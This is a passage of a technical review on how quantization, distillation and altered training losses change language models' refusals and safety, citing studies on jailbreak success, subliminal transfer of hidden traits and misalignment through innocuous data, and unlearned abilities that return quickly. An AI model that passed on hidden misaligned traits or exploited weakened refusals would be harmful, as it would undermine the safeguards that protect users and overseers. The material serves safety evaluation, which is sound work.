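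The largest study of refusals reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models from six families at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and at six temperatures from 0 to 1. They collected 2,000 responses for each of 161 configurations, about 322,000 in total. A panel of six models judged whether each attempt to obtain harmful content had succeeded.

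For seven of the nine models, attacks succeeded no more often at 4 bits than at 16. Safety clearly worsened in SmolLM3 3B, the least safe model to begin with, as the attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal describe standard quantization as usually neutral for safety and consider it reasonable for strongly aligned models.

They found temperature to be the larger risk. At temperature 1, their measure of unstable decisions reached 53% for vulnerable models, even where the average success rate of attacks had changed little. Low precision and high temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects. A developer who tests a model once at temperature 0 and deploys it at temperature 1 may therefore learn less about its safety than one who quantizes it and tests it repeatedly under realistic settings.

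Human raters found that at least one quantized model gave unsafe answers about as often as its original. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, had five linguists label answers to 1,067 difficult questions about safety. The linguists rated 7.4% of the original Llama 3.1 8B's answers as unsafe, compared with 7.8% for a 4-bit copy made with the quantization method QUIK. A 2-bit copy made with another method, QuIP#, gave unsafe answers 13.5% of the time and unintelligible ones 6.3% of the time.

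The best 4-bit method depended on the model. According to an automated judge, QUIK raised the share of safe answers by 0.2 percentage points in Llama but lowered it by 8.4 points in Mistral 7B. AWQ lowered it by 3.6 points in Llama and 1.7 points in Mistral.

### Opposite shifts from errors of the same size

The noise baseline showed that most individual flips in Kaya's tests were random, but two of the three models also shifted systematically, in opposite directions. When replies began with a prefilled compliant opening and sampling was off, 4-bit Qwen2.5 3B replied harmfully to 68 requests where the original had not, and the reverse happened on 33, raising the rate of harmful replies from 18.0% to 24.2%. On 400 jailbreak prompts without a prefilled opening, 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B complied 34.8% of the time, compared with 45.0% for the original. Qwen3 4B did not change significantly in either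 test.

Llama also refused harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak more often, 15.2% of the time instead of 9.5%, so it had not simply become safer. A similar change could explain some of the lower attack success rates in the larger study, since a model that refuses more requests of every kind will also resist more attacks.

Kaya tested whether these shifts came from the size of the rounding error or its pattern by adding errors of the same size to the original weights, either by shuffling the real rounding error or by drawing random noise. Six such copies of each model changed the rate of harmful replies by close to zero on average, but individual copies of Llama changed it by −7.3 to +6.5 points. When Kaya used the real error and changed only its scale, the shift grew roughly in proportion to the scale.

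Half of Llama's real error lowered compliance by 5.8 points, although the loss in likelihood was only 0.005 nats per token instead of 0.038. This fits the local approximation, in which a tiny divergence can come with a noticeable change in refusals. Even an accurate forecast of perplexity from the linearity theorem would not have revealed the drop in compliance.

These results suggest why some studies find that quantization makes models refuse more and others find that it makes them refuse less. Each quantized copy has its own pattern of error, and different patterns of the same size can push refusals up or down. Six random copies are too few to say how unusual a 10-point shift is.

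The pattern of error can also affect other learned behavior. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026), a model had learned a preference from training data that did not mention it. The preference was stable at 8 bits. At 4 bits, one quantization method strengthened it and another weakened it, although the two methods' errors were similar in size.

### Reconciling the results

The studies mostly agree that storing weights in 8 bits rarely changes average behavior and that storing them in 3 bits or fewer often does. They disagree about 4 bits, where the typical change in refusals seems small but some copies lose many of their refusals.

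What the developer quantizes matters as much as the number of bits. Qwen2.5 7B lost 90% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache, but its refusal rate fell by at most 2.7 points with Q4_K_M weights. Results also differ between 8-bit formats. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, the same model lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit floating-point format for the cache and 7.1% with another, compared with 0.2% for evenly spaced 8-bit rounding.

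Knowing the quantization method is not enough to predict the result either. With AWQ weights, Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate fell 23 points in Kadadekar's test, while Kaya found no significant change. With GPTQ weights, its refusal rate fell 21 points in Kadadekar's tests, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks also fell 5 points in Kaya's. The two studies used different quantized copies and different prompts, and either difference could explain the conflict. Both found little change with Q4_K_M, but two studies of small models are not enough to show that the format is safe in general.

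The original model's safety also seems to matter. SmolLM3 could have been damaged because the original refused by only narrow margins. Size predicts the damage less reliably. Larger reward models had fewer flips, but Hua and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger language models on bias, and Qwen2.5 72B still lost 98% of its refusals with a 2-bit cache.

Pairing does not remove the judge's errors. Suppose a judge mislabels 5% of answers at random and the two models word their answers differently. Even if both models refuse the same requests, the judge will report flips on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of them. These false flips cancel in the average, but consistent errors may not. Qwen2.5 3B's shift toward harmful replies was 6.2 points according to Kaya's main judge, 11.0 according to a second judge, and 19.4 according to human labels (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 33.4). Much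 of the disagreement concerned replies that the test had cut off just as they began to comply. Kaya did all the human labeling, without knowing which model wrote each reply.

A finding of "no change" may also mean only that the test had too few prompts to detect a change. With a flip rate of 10%, a paired test needs about 8,000 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of one percentage point in the refusal rate. With the 562 prompts in Kaya's main test, the drop would have to be nearly 4 points to have the same chance of being detected.

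## Teacher and student experiments on safety behavior

A quantized model's weights stay close to the original's, but a distilled student's weights can end up almost anywhere, because training only pushes its outputs toward the teacher's on the training prompts. The student may therefore behave differently from the teacher on other prompts and respond differently to further training. Its activations can also change in ways that can't be seen in the training text, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee similar activations. Researchers have found safety problems arising from each of these three differences.

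### Safe answers that made students less safe

Safety training covers English better than most other languages. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve refusals in other languages through distillation. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and fine-tuned three open models on its answers using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

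They then tested the students on MultiJail, a separate set of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, six of which did not appear in the training data. GPT-4o judged the answers and rated 3.1% of o1-mini's own answers as unsafe. The table shows the students' unsafe rates.

| Student | Before training | Trained on all answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
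| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Gemma's increase of 16.6 percentage points amounts to about 520 more unsafe answers. When the researchers repeated the training with other random seeds, the increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted, but Llama's was not statistically significant.

Another model classified 57% of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals and 33% as borderline refusals, which discussed the subject of the request without giving harmful help. For instance, o1-mini might give a careful account of a controversial historical event or steer a role-play away from danger. A student can learn to engage with such requests without learning where o1-mini would stop. Training on simple refusals alone (right-hand column) made Llama and Qwen safer than before and cut Gemma's increase to 7 points. But a model trained only on refusals may also refuse harmless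 requests, which MultiJail does not test.

Some of the increase may have nothing to do with the teacher, because Zhang and colleagues compared the students with the same models before training, and earlier work had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals by itself. The students' accuracy on grade-school mathematics also fell by 5 to 8 points, which suggests more general damage. Nobody could measure how closely the students matched o1-mini, even on the training prompts, because OpenAI does not provide the model's token probabilities.

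In some languages, the students may have become less safe because they became more fluent. Before training, 87% of Qwen's answers in Swahili were unintelligible or irrelevant. Training reduced that share by about 10%, and unsafe answers rose by a similar amount.

Unsafe answers also rose in further tests on larger models, by 8.4 points for Llama 2 13B and 6.8 points for Gemma 3 12B, but by only 0.9 points for Qwen3 14B.

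### A preference transmitted through numbers

The student models in Zhang and colleagues' experiments became less safe than their teacher. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a student can also copy more from its teacher than the training data appear to contain, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They keep only the outputs made up entirely of numbers and separators, and fine-tune a second copy of the same model on them, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favorite animal, this student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models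 and less consistently in open models. Students could also inherit misalignment from numbers, computer code or written reasoning.

### The one-step theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this effect, which Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate using derivatives. The teacher and student start from the same weights. Learning the trait changes the teacher's weights by Δ. If the change is small, the teacher's outputs on any set of prompts change by JΔ, where J holds the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. The student then takes one gradient step, with learning rate η, to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's:

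δ = ηJᵀJΔ

The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is

Δ · δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about, and it points partly toward that change unless the teacher's outputs on those prompts stayed the same. If the teacher learned the trait in one small gradient step, Δ points in the direction that reduces the trait loss fastest, so a small enough step by the student also reduces that loss.

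A hypothetical model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. It outputs a on questions about animals and a + b on lists of numbers. The teacher learns to output 1 on questions about animals, which changes a to 1, so its output on numbers also becomes 1. A student that starts from the same weights and trains only on the teacher's outputs on numbers raises both weights equally and ends at a = b = 0.5. It matches the teacher on numbers, and its output on animals has risen from 0 to 0.5.

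Now suppose the student starts at a = 0 and b = 2. Its output on numbers is 2, so training lowers both weights by 0.5. It again matches the teacher exactly on numbers, but its output on animals falls to −0.5, further from the teacher's. The difference between the two models' outputs comes entirely from the trait if they share a starting point, but otherwise most of it can come from elsewhere. In a real network, different initial weights usually also change J, so the same weight change has different effects in each model.

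### What happens after the first step

The theorem does not cover later steps, because J changes as the student learns. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive a similar guarantee for a network with separate sets of outputs. They find that training over many steps breaks the symmetry the guarantee depends on.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested subliminal learning over about 300 training steps. Their small network had ten outputs for the handwritten digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student started from the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, students that had never trained on a digit classified 55% of digits correctly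 on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

The researchers then repeated the training but removed the part of each step that would have improved digit recognition. Accuracy fell by 45 points to 10%, but the distillation loss curve looked the same, so the loss could not be used to distinguish these students from the earlier ones. The removed part was tiny: the cosine similarity between the distillation and digit-recognition gradients averaged 0.0075 and was positive in 78% of steps. This method is hard to use as a defense because it requires knowing which trait to remove.

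Transfer also depends on which of the teacher's outputs the student is trained to match. Zhang and Chen trained networks to recognize both digits and clothing, then trained the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. They trained the student to match only the teacher's outputs for digits. In a small fully connected network, the student made the trouser and sandal error 41% as often as the teacher, but in convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, it almost never did. The theorem allows this because a change in the teacher may barely affect the outputs that the student matches.

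### Why language models differ

In language models, much of the hidden change is a shift in the activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction to love an animal acts much like adding a fixed vector to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they reset the student's activations along this vector to the original model's values, more than half of the trait disappeared. Preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer, and adding the vectors for those animals to the original model had no effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that the student's shift also resembled the teacher's in a model that processes both images and text, with a cosine similarity of 0.63.

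The effect can depend heavily on the test's context. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5 7B, the original model named wolves in 8.9% of answers. A student trained on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher named them in 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. A developer who tested the student only with the empty prompt would probably have missed the trait.

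Nief and colleagues found no transfer when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, and Blank and colleagues found none with plain gradient descent. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) achieved transfer in Pythia 160M, a small open model, when they trained all the weights with plain gradient descent. These limits therefore seem to depend on the model and the training settings.

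Tang and colleagues also found transfer between models with different initial weights, which *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had argued was impossible, but this transfer was much weaker. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did, compared with 19% when initial weights and data order both differed. Among these students, the median increase in the animal's probability was 35 percentage points for the same model and 0.8 points for different ones. Many runs between different models also trained the student for so long that it became worse at predicting ordinary text.

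Transfer between models was more common when students matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. It occurred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. This signal was less hidden, though, because it included the probability of the word "bear" itself. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, excluding animal names from the loss sharply reduced transfer within the same model and almost eliminated it from Pythia 160M to Pythia 410M.

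### Misaligned teachers and harmless text

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether misalignment passes from teacher to student in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The teachers were copies of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on one narrow type of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice. The students started from the original Llama and learned from a teacher's answers to harmless prompts. For the general prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash first removed any answers it judged misaligned.

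The original Llama gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of test prompts, and the teachers to 83.3%. The table shows the rates for the students.

| Training prompts | Student learned from the teacher's text | Student learned from the teacher's full probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| General requests | 57.6% | 71.5% |
| Mathematics problems | 25.6% | 31.8% |

Some subtly bad advice may have passed the filter, since the general prompts included requests for advice. This is less likely to explain the results for mathematics. In another test, the text was the correct reference solutions, and the teacher supplied only the probabilities. The students' misalignment rate was still 21.8%, about three times the original model's. Misalignment also transferred in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text.

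Transfer was weaker in Qwen3 14B, the largest model tested, where students that learned from the full probabilities averaged 39.7%. These figures are for the best learning rate with each method, so a typical run might transfer less. The teacher and student also started from the same weights, which makes transfer easier. Aligned teachers brought misaligned students almost back to the original model's rates.

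### Equal outputs and different speeds of relearning

Developers sometimes want to remove an ability from a model, such as knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. This is called unlearning. One goal is to make the model's outputs match those of an "oracle" model that never had the ability. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether matching the oracle's outputs would be enough to remove the ability.

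A model with 100 million parameters was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. A second model, the oracle, had the same architecture but was trained only on the English. The oracle was then distilled into two students, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both students matched the oracle on English and Korean text, with KL divergence approaching zero.

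Next, the researchers trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates and compared each model's fastest relearning. The student that started from the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same happened in a second experiment, which tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

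A model that has unlearned an ability can match the outputs of a model that never had it on every input, yet learn it faster. Suppose that the strength of an ability is the product of two weights, u and v, and that a fully trained model has u = 1 and v = 5. Unlearning sets u to 0. A model that never had the ability has u = 0 and v = 0.1. Both products are 0, so prompting can't distinguish the two models. But a gradient step changes u in proportion to v, so it changes the product in proportion to v². Since v² is 25 for the unlearned model and 0.01 for the other, the unlearned model initially gains the ability 2,500 times as fast.

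A model can relearn removed material without seeing examples of it. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) showed that image classifiers' accuracy on forgotten examples could recover from about 50% to nearly 100% after fine-tuning only on the examples they were meant to keep.

### The cost of a more durable removal

Lee and colleagues' remedy is to apply an ordinary unlearning method first and then distill the result into a new model with random weights. No oracle is needed, and the new model relearned the ability much more slowly. However, training a new model from scratch is expensive. They therefore also tried UNDO, a cheaper version in which the student starts from partly damaged weights:

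θ_new = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α is a number between 0 and 1. A larger α erases more of the old weights, which slows relearning but also means the student needs more training to recover its other abilities.

At its strongest setting, UNDO made relearning as slow as in a model retrained without the unwanted data, while using 60% to 80% as much compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas retraining requires someone to identify all the unwanted material in it.

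Lee and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 2B on questions about biology and cybersecurity that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. UNDO slowed relearning, but it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general exam, by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect the student trained too little, since its training data amounted to only 0.015% of Gemma's original data. The experiment doesn't show whether a fully trained large model would lose less general ability.

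### Which tests would find each problem

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, student models diverged from a safe teacher on prompts outside the training data. Testing with new prompts in several languages is enough to detect this. Subliminal learning makes the student more like its teacher, so the problem comes from the teacher. Reading the training text will not reveal it, but questioning the student can, if the tester asks about the right trait in a context where it appears. No set of prompts is enough to show whether an ability could return. To test that, a developer has to fine-tune the model and measure how quickly the ability comes back.

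The student's initial weights matter in both of the latter cases. A student that has the same initial weights as its teacher picks up hidden traits most easily, and one that starts from weights containing an unwanted ability relearns it fastest. Starting from random weights should reduce both risks, though Tang and colleagues' results suggest that it would not completely prevent hidden transfer. Developers often start from weights derived from the teacher's instead, because this improves distillation.

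The clearest evidence comes from the experiments with the smallest models, by Kitkana and Arora and by Lee and colleagues. Both teams made the students' distillation losses nearly equal and changed only one part of the training, so they could identify the cause. Zhang and colleagues' experiment is closer to what a developer might do, but it is harder to say why their students became less safe.

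## Experiments that change the measure a method is trained on

If a method does damage because it minimizes the wrong error, then changing only that error should reduce the damage. Removing the dominant direction before training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) was one such test. Researchers have run others on SAEs, natural language autoencoders (NLAs), quantization and distillation. Most of the new losses improved the result they targeted, but most also made something else worse. Several experiments changed more than the loss, which makes it harder to tell what caused the improvement.

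### Sparse autoencoders trained on outputs or on probes

In 2024, Braun and colleagues added a second term to an SAE's squared-error loss, the KL divergence between the model's normal output and its output when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. Deshpande says these end-to-end SAEs aim to preserve the behavior of the later layers, whose weights stay fixed. In 2025, Karvonen recovered much of the benefit with less compute by fine-tuning briefly on both terms.

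A low output error doesn't guarantee that the SAE has found the features the model used. Suppose the log-odds of refusing are 4(a + b), where a is 1 if the request is about something dangerous and b is 1 if the user states a bad intention. If the activation (a, b) is (1, 0) and the SAE rebuilds it as (0, 1), the log-odds are still 4 and the KL divergence is zero, but a researcher who reads the features will conclude that the model refused because of the user's intention. The squared error is 2, so keeping squared error in the loss discourages such swaps without ruling them out.

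Deshpande's own method, the decoder-preserving SAE, uses linear probes instead of the model's output. A probe predicts some property of the text, such as its language, from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. If X holds n activations, one per row, the best probe's predictions of any property y are K_X y, where

K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

and λ penalizes large probe weights. The new loss adds a multiple of ‖K_X − K_X̂‖² to the squared error, where X̂ holds the reconstructions. This term is small if probes fitted to the reconstructions make nearly the same predictions as probes fitted to the original activations.

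The probe term also misses some errors. If the SAE swapped a and b in every text, newly fitted probes would work just as well on the swapped coordinates, and the term would be zero. The later layers can't adapt to the swap as new probes can, so Deshpande keeps the squared error in the loss.

On GPT-2 small, Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs, with the two in each pair differing only in the loss. The new loss reduced the disagreement between probes by 10.6% to 11.4% on new text, and squared error was slightly lower in every pair. The KL divergence caused by substituting the reconstructions was also 1.0% to 2.6% lower. Despite these average improvements, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower than with the ordinary SAEs on prompts where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. In a single pair on Pythia 160M, the new loss also made detecting concepts from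 five features slightly less accurate.

The gain also varied across properties. The new SAEs were clearly better on 67% to 69% of randomly generated properties and clearly worse on 9% to 10%. In an experiment with artificial data, Deshpande specified in advance a family of properties to protect, which cut the disagreement for new members of that family by 25%. An auditor could do this for a property known to matter, but not for one nobody has thought of.

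### A test with known features

Nobody knows the true features of an ordinary language model, so *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) builds a small one whose features are known. The model, trained on simple children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each layer, and at most eight of them can fire for any token. A neuron that fires adds its own fixed vector, scaled by its strength, to the layer's output. An SAE should find these vectors. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Given short descriptions of them, another model could tell with 87% accuracy whether they fired, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

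The researchers compared an SAE, which rebuilds a layer's output from that same output, with a transcoder, which predicts the output from the layer's input. Both minimized squared error on the output and used eight of 8,192 learned directions at a time. For each true vector, they then found the closest learned direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.47 for the SAE and 0.71 for the transcoder. Random directions would have scored about 0.24.

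The transcoder's reconstruction error was also about a quarter of the SAE's, even though the SAE's input is the same output it has to reconstruct. This is probably because the output has only 256 coordinates, so 8,192 vectors overlap heavily and many combinations of them have almost the same sum. The layer's input indicates more directly which neurons will fire. Korznikov and colleagues similarly conclude that reproducing a computation rules out convenient but false decompositions.

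This experiment changed the method's input but kept its error measure, and the version with the better reconstruction score also had the better features. The test also suits transcoders, because each neuron's firing strength in this model depends on a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, and a transcoder has the same form. The transcoder kept its advantage when the researchers changed the number of active directions and the rule for choosing them. However, some features of a larger model may depend on the input in more complicated ways. Transcoders also apply only to a component with an input and an output, while an SAE can describe any activation.

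Korznikov and colleagues did not test an SAE trained on the model's output probabilities. Testing one in their model would show directly whether such SAEs find the true features or reproduce the model's behavior without them.

### Rewarding an NLA for names that appear in the text

An NLA's usual reward doesn't measure whether its description is true. One researcher tried to correct this in an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B by adding a second term to the reward. This term is the share of names, numbers and similar details in the description that appear word for word in the source text.

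Such a penalty could have made reconstruction worse, because the details carried much of the information even though most of them were false. Replacing them with others of the same kind, such as one company's name with another's, lowered the variance explained by 0.22, while rewriting the themes and keeping the details lowered it by only 0.07. But after 800 more training steps with the new reward, the share of details found in the text rose from 12% to 42%, and the variance explained went from 0.413 to 0.419. AI judges preferred the new descriptions about 84% of the time.

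The result suggests that at least some false details are avoidable and that reconstruction doesn't depend on them. However, the test was small and used only one model, and more than half of the details still did not appear in the text. The new term also directly rewarded the main measure of success. A description can score well on that measure by copying names from the text and making false statements about them.

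The term also penalizes some true claims. If a description correctly names the rhyme the model has planned for a half-finished poem, the check counts the word as false because it isn't in the text yet. Enough training on the new reward would turn the descriptions into accurate lists of names from a text the auditor can already read.

### When a lower calibration loss makes a quantized model worse

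Calibration loss is the change in a layer's output on sample text when its weights are rounded. *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the rounding with the smallest calibration loss can do worse than another rounding on a new input. In a simplified version of the paper's example, two weights, −0.1 and 1, must each become a whole number. The layer's input is always (1, 0.1) in the sample text, but later it is (0, 1).

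| Weights | Output for (1, 0.1) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original (−0.1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Rounded to (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Rounded to (0, 1) | 0.1 | 1 |

Calibration selects (0, 0), which has no error on the sample, over (0, 1), which has a squared error of 0.01. On the new input, (0, 0) has a squared error of 1 and (0, 1) has none. Rounding each weight to the nearest whole number would have given (0, 1). More sample text of the same kind doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of a loss that is lower for the wrong weights.

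Zhao and colleagues took a 3-bit AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B and changed the rounding in one layer at a time to lower the calibration loss. In 18 of 32 trials, the model's perplexity rose even on the calibration text. In another experiment, 413 of 560 changes that lowered the calibration loss raised perplexity on new text. With a GPTQ copy, 264 of 560 did. The 560 changes are not independent, since they are five related changes to each of 112 weight matrices. But in these already quantized models, lowering the loss further was at best about as likely to lower perplexity as to raise it.

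The calibration loss can still be useful, but most of the benefit of minimizing it may come early, with later steps fitting peculiarities of the sample text. When the researchers further minimized the loss in a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B made with GPTQ, perplexity rose by orders of magnitude.

Their remedy, distributionally robust quantization (DRQ), adds a term for inputs unlike the sample:

calibration loss + α · max_u ‖(Ŵ − W)u‖²

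W holds the original weights, Ŵ holds the rounded ones, and α sets how much the new term counts. The maximum is taken over input directions u, with more room for change in directions that were weak in the sample text. If all directions count equally, the new term in the example is 1.01α for (0, 0) and 0.01α for (0, 1), so (0, 1), the better choice, has the lower total for any α above 0.01.

Every 3-bit and 4-bit Llama model tested had higher average accuracy on seven standard tests with DRQ than without it. The 3-bit GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B improved from 55.8% to 60.2%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. At 4 bits, where less accuracy had been lost, the eight gains ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. Perplexity rose very slightly in a few cases, and a 3-bit copy of Qwen3 30B got worse on two of the seven tests. None of the tests measured refusals.

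A change in inputs cannot explain the 18 trials in which perplexity rose on the same text. In those trials, the layer's output moved closer to the original on average, but the remaining error probably lay in directions that matter more to the later layers. Zhao and colleagues mention other methods that use the model's final output to address this problem. GuidedQuant uses gradients of the model's loss to weight errors in a layer's output, and LFQ matches the original model's token probabilities when it rounds the last part of the model.

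### Quantizing toward the aligned model and away from its predecessor

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety*, aim at safety more directly. Their loss uses two reference models, the fine-tuned chat model that they want to quantize and the pretrained model that it came from, which had no safety training:

loss = D(p_chat‖p_q) − α · D(p_pre‖p_q)

Here p_q is the quantized model's distribution. The first term covers the 500 tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probability, and pulls the quantized model toward the chat model. The second covers the 500 tokens on which the two reference models differ most, and pushes the quantized model away from the pretrained one. The method keeps the original weights fixed and learns how to rescale and rotate weights and activations before rounding both to 4 bits, which loses more precision than rounding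 the weights alone.

The researchers also trained with three more conventional losses under the same conditions. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, and MMLU is a general exam.

| Training loss | Squared output error | Perplexity | MMLU | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized model | – | 7.23 | 68.3% | 62.6% |
| Squared error | 0.437 | 8.37 | 62.2% | 57.2% |
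| KL, all tokens | 0.449 | 8.28 | 62.3% | 58.0% |
| KL, likeliest tokens | 0.457 | 8.29 | 62.8% | 57.5% |
| Alignment-aware | 0.456 | 8.41 | 62.7% | 60.1% |

The alignment-aware loss recovered about half of the safety score lost with squared error, but it had the highest perplexity. Replacing squared error with KL made much less difference. Wee and colleagues adjusted only the transformations before rounding, so their comparison may understate what a KL loss can do. Quantization-aware distillation also uses a KL loss, but it trains the model's weights to match the original's probabilities.

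The improvement was smaller on other models. On Llama 2 7B, alignment-aware quantization scored 0.8 points higher on SafetyBench than OSTQuant, the method it builds on, but perplexity rose from 7.28 to 7.56. On Mistral 7B, the score was 0.7 points higher and perplexity rose from 7.07 to 7.42. In a comparison of methods on Qwen2 7B, alignment-aware quantization also left the model most resistant to jailbreaks.

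The second term of the loss can push a model past its target. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the chat model refuses with probability 90% and the pretrained model with probability 40%. At the researchers' setting of α = 0.75, a quantized model that also refuses with probability 90% has a loss of −0.56. One that refuses with probability 99% has a loss of −1.43, and the loss keeps falling without limit as the probability approaches 100%. Wee and colleagues argue that, with α = 1 and all tokens included, the loss is lowest when the quantized model matches the chat model exactly, but in this example the loss also keeps falling past that point when α = 1.

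The method can adjust only a small set of parameters, which limits how much the model can change. When the researchers used all tokens and set α to 1, perplexity rose to 69,031, but with their selection of 500 tokens it stayed at 8.43. A milder overshoot would show up as refusals of harmless requests, which perplexity, SafetyBench, general exams and jailbreak tests would not detect.

### Safety training on the model's own answers

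Unlike fine-tuning on fixed answers, on-policy distillation measures a student model's error on text the student writes, including answers that begin badly. Two recent methods apply on-policy distillation to safety training.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two training methods, OPSA and ThinkSafe. In OPSA, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student with an extra instruction to refuse harmful requests or to help with harmless ones, and the student learns to behave as if it had the same instruction. In ThinkSafe, the model also writes its training answers with the help of an instruction, but does so once, before training. The table shows averages over five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

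| | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning and coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3 |
| Fine-tuned on fixed answers (ThinkSafe) | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8 |
| On-policy (OPSA) | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9 |

OPSA was better on all three averages and kept almost all of the original reasoning ability. Fu and colleagues suggest this is because the decision to refuse depends on very few tokens. In one of their models, the teacher and student disagreed most within the first ten tokens of an answer, on openings such as "Sure" and "Here". Fine-tuning on fixed answers gives every token the same weight, while on-policy KL has little effect where the teacher and student already agree.

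The results for individual models were less consistent. Qwen3 1.7B refused 20.8% of one set of harmless requests after OPSA, compared with 7.6% after ThinkSafe. Two models scored 4 to 5 points lower on one of the two coding tests. OPSA largely blocked attacks that fill in the start of a compliant answer, reducing their success to zero in two models. But PAIR, an attack that keeps rewriting a request until it works, succeeded more often against OPSA than against ThinkSafe in three of the five models.

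The comparison also changes several things at once. Besides training on the student's current answers, OPSA matches the teacher's probabilities instead of single tokens and uses an instruction chosen from 30 candidates. Any of these could account for part of the gain.

A second method, on-policy consistency training (OPCT), gives the teacher and student different versions of the same prompt. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, show the teacher, for example, a plain exam question and the student the same question with a remark that a certain wrong answer is correct. The student answers, and at each token t the loss compares how likely the two models consider its choice:

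ln p_student(y_t | altered prompt) − ln p_teacher(y_t | plain prompt)

Averaged over the student's own answers, this is a reverse KL divergence. It is zero when the student ignores the remark.

Before training, three models adopted the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time on average. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers lowered this to 11.2%, and OPCT lowered it to 8.1%. In a jailbreak experiment, both kinds of training stopped nearly all attacks from a fixed set. For a harder test, Han and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each model. The attackers succeeded on about 12% of requests with the fine-tuned Qwen3 4B and 4% with the fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, compared with 0% and 1% after OPCT. The two methods were about equal on the third model, gpt-oss-20b. The paper's abstract gives the fine-tuned models an average defense rate of 87%, but these results imply about 95%.

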